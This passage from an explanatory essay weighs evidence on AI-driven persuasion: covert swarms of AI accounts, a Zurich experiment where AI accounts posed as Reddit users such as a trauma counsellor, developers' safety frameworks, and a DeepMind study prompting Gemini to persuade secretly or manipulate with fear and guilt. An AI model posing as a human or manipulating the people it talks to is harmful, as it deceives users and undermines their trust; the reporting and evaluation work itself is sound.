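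A swarm would partly avoid the problem of demand, because people don't have to look for misinformation if it arrives in a discussion about gardening, from someone they have chatted with for weeks. It also doesn't need one convincing argument. People often treat the number of others who hold a view as evidence for it, so realism would matter mainly in making the swarm look like a crowd of real people.

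A secret experiment on Reddit offers some support. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on Change My View, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue. The accounts posed as ordinary users, including a trauma counsellor, and posted more than a thousand comments. According to a draft of the results, the AI accounts changed users' minds at least three times as often as human commenters did. The researchers decided not to publish after the forum's moderators revealed the experiment and users objected.

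Those who doubt the threat can reply that people on this forum have asked for an argument and will read it, whereas propagandists lack such an audience. The covert assistant that Velez and colleagues tested had little effect partly because it rarely had a chance to persuade anyone. A swarm would also need many accounts that survive a platform's checks. Anthropic exposed an early version of such a swarm in 2025. By the company's account, the operation interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of its posts went viral.

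People who argue that swarms of AI-run accounts are effective say that a swarm doesn't need any post to go viral, and that a successful one might never appear in a threat report. This is a fair point about the limits of detection, but it makes their claim hard to test. The best test would be for a platform to measure how often real users reply to, follow and copy AI-run accounts compared with fake accounts run by humans.

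The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led with more than 100 other experts, concludes that in experiments, AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing. It also says that people have used AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely, and that this use may increase as the technology improves.

The evidence since then fits that cautious view better than either alternative. AI-made advertising has become common in American campaigns, and the Iranian articles show that AI text can get into real outlets. But nobody has shown that a covert AI operation changed many people's opinions. The results so far fit Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument well. Their argument is weakest where AI changes how people encounter a message, because we can't infer from people's limited appetite for false news articles how they will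 respond to an AI posing as a friend.

### How developers treat the risk

Developers disagree about whether persuasion is one of the most serious risks of AI. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in 2023, included persuasion among the dangerous abilities the company measures before it releases a model. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse like the ones described above.

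The new framework reserves its tracked categories for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Propaganda seldom causes measurable harm on that scale. But investigators find misuse only after a model is available, whereas testing could reveal a jump in persuasiveness before propagandists had access to the model.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model would reach the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing additional harm on a severe scale. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, had not reached it.

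Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, explain how Google DeepMind tests for this. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided money between two invented investment funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. They were then randomly assigned to one of three groups:

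- One group read cards that mostly favoured one side.
- Another talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a secret instruction to argue for one side but not to deceive.
- The last group talked to the same model with instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had the chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, for example, they could sign a petition or give part of their bonus to a campaign group. The groups and products were fictional, but participants didn't learn this until the end.

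On public policy, both versions of the model changed opinions and won signatures more often than the cards did, but donations did not differ significantly. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. Results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, so tests in those two countries may not predict results elsewhere.

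Manipulative tactics added little. In the policy conversations, they appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't, yet the two versions had similar effects on opinions and behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, and attacks on an outside group with more. These last two findings are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting.

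The comparison with cards also limits what the results can show about uplift. They show what a conversation with AI adds beyond a few written arguments, not what it adds beyond a skilled human persuader, which a well-funded propagandist already has. Akbulut and colleagues say they tested only the risk of a model manipulating the person it is talking to, not the use of AI to make material for influence campaigns.

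This kind of test would therefore not detect an operation like the Iranian one. Its operators needed competent copy editing rather than a model that could manipulate people in conversation, and models were capable of that editing well before Gemini 3 Pro.
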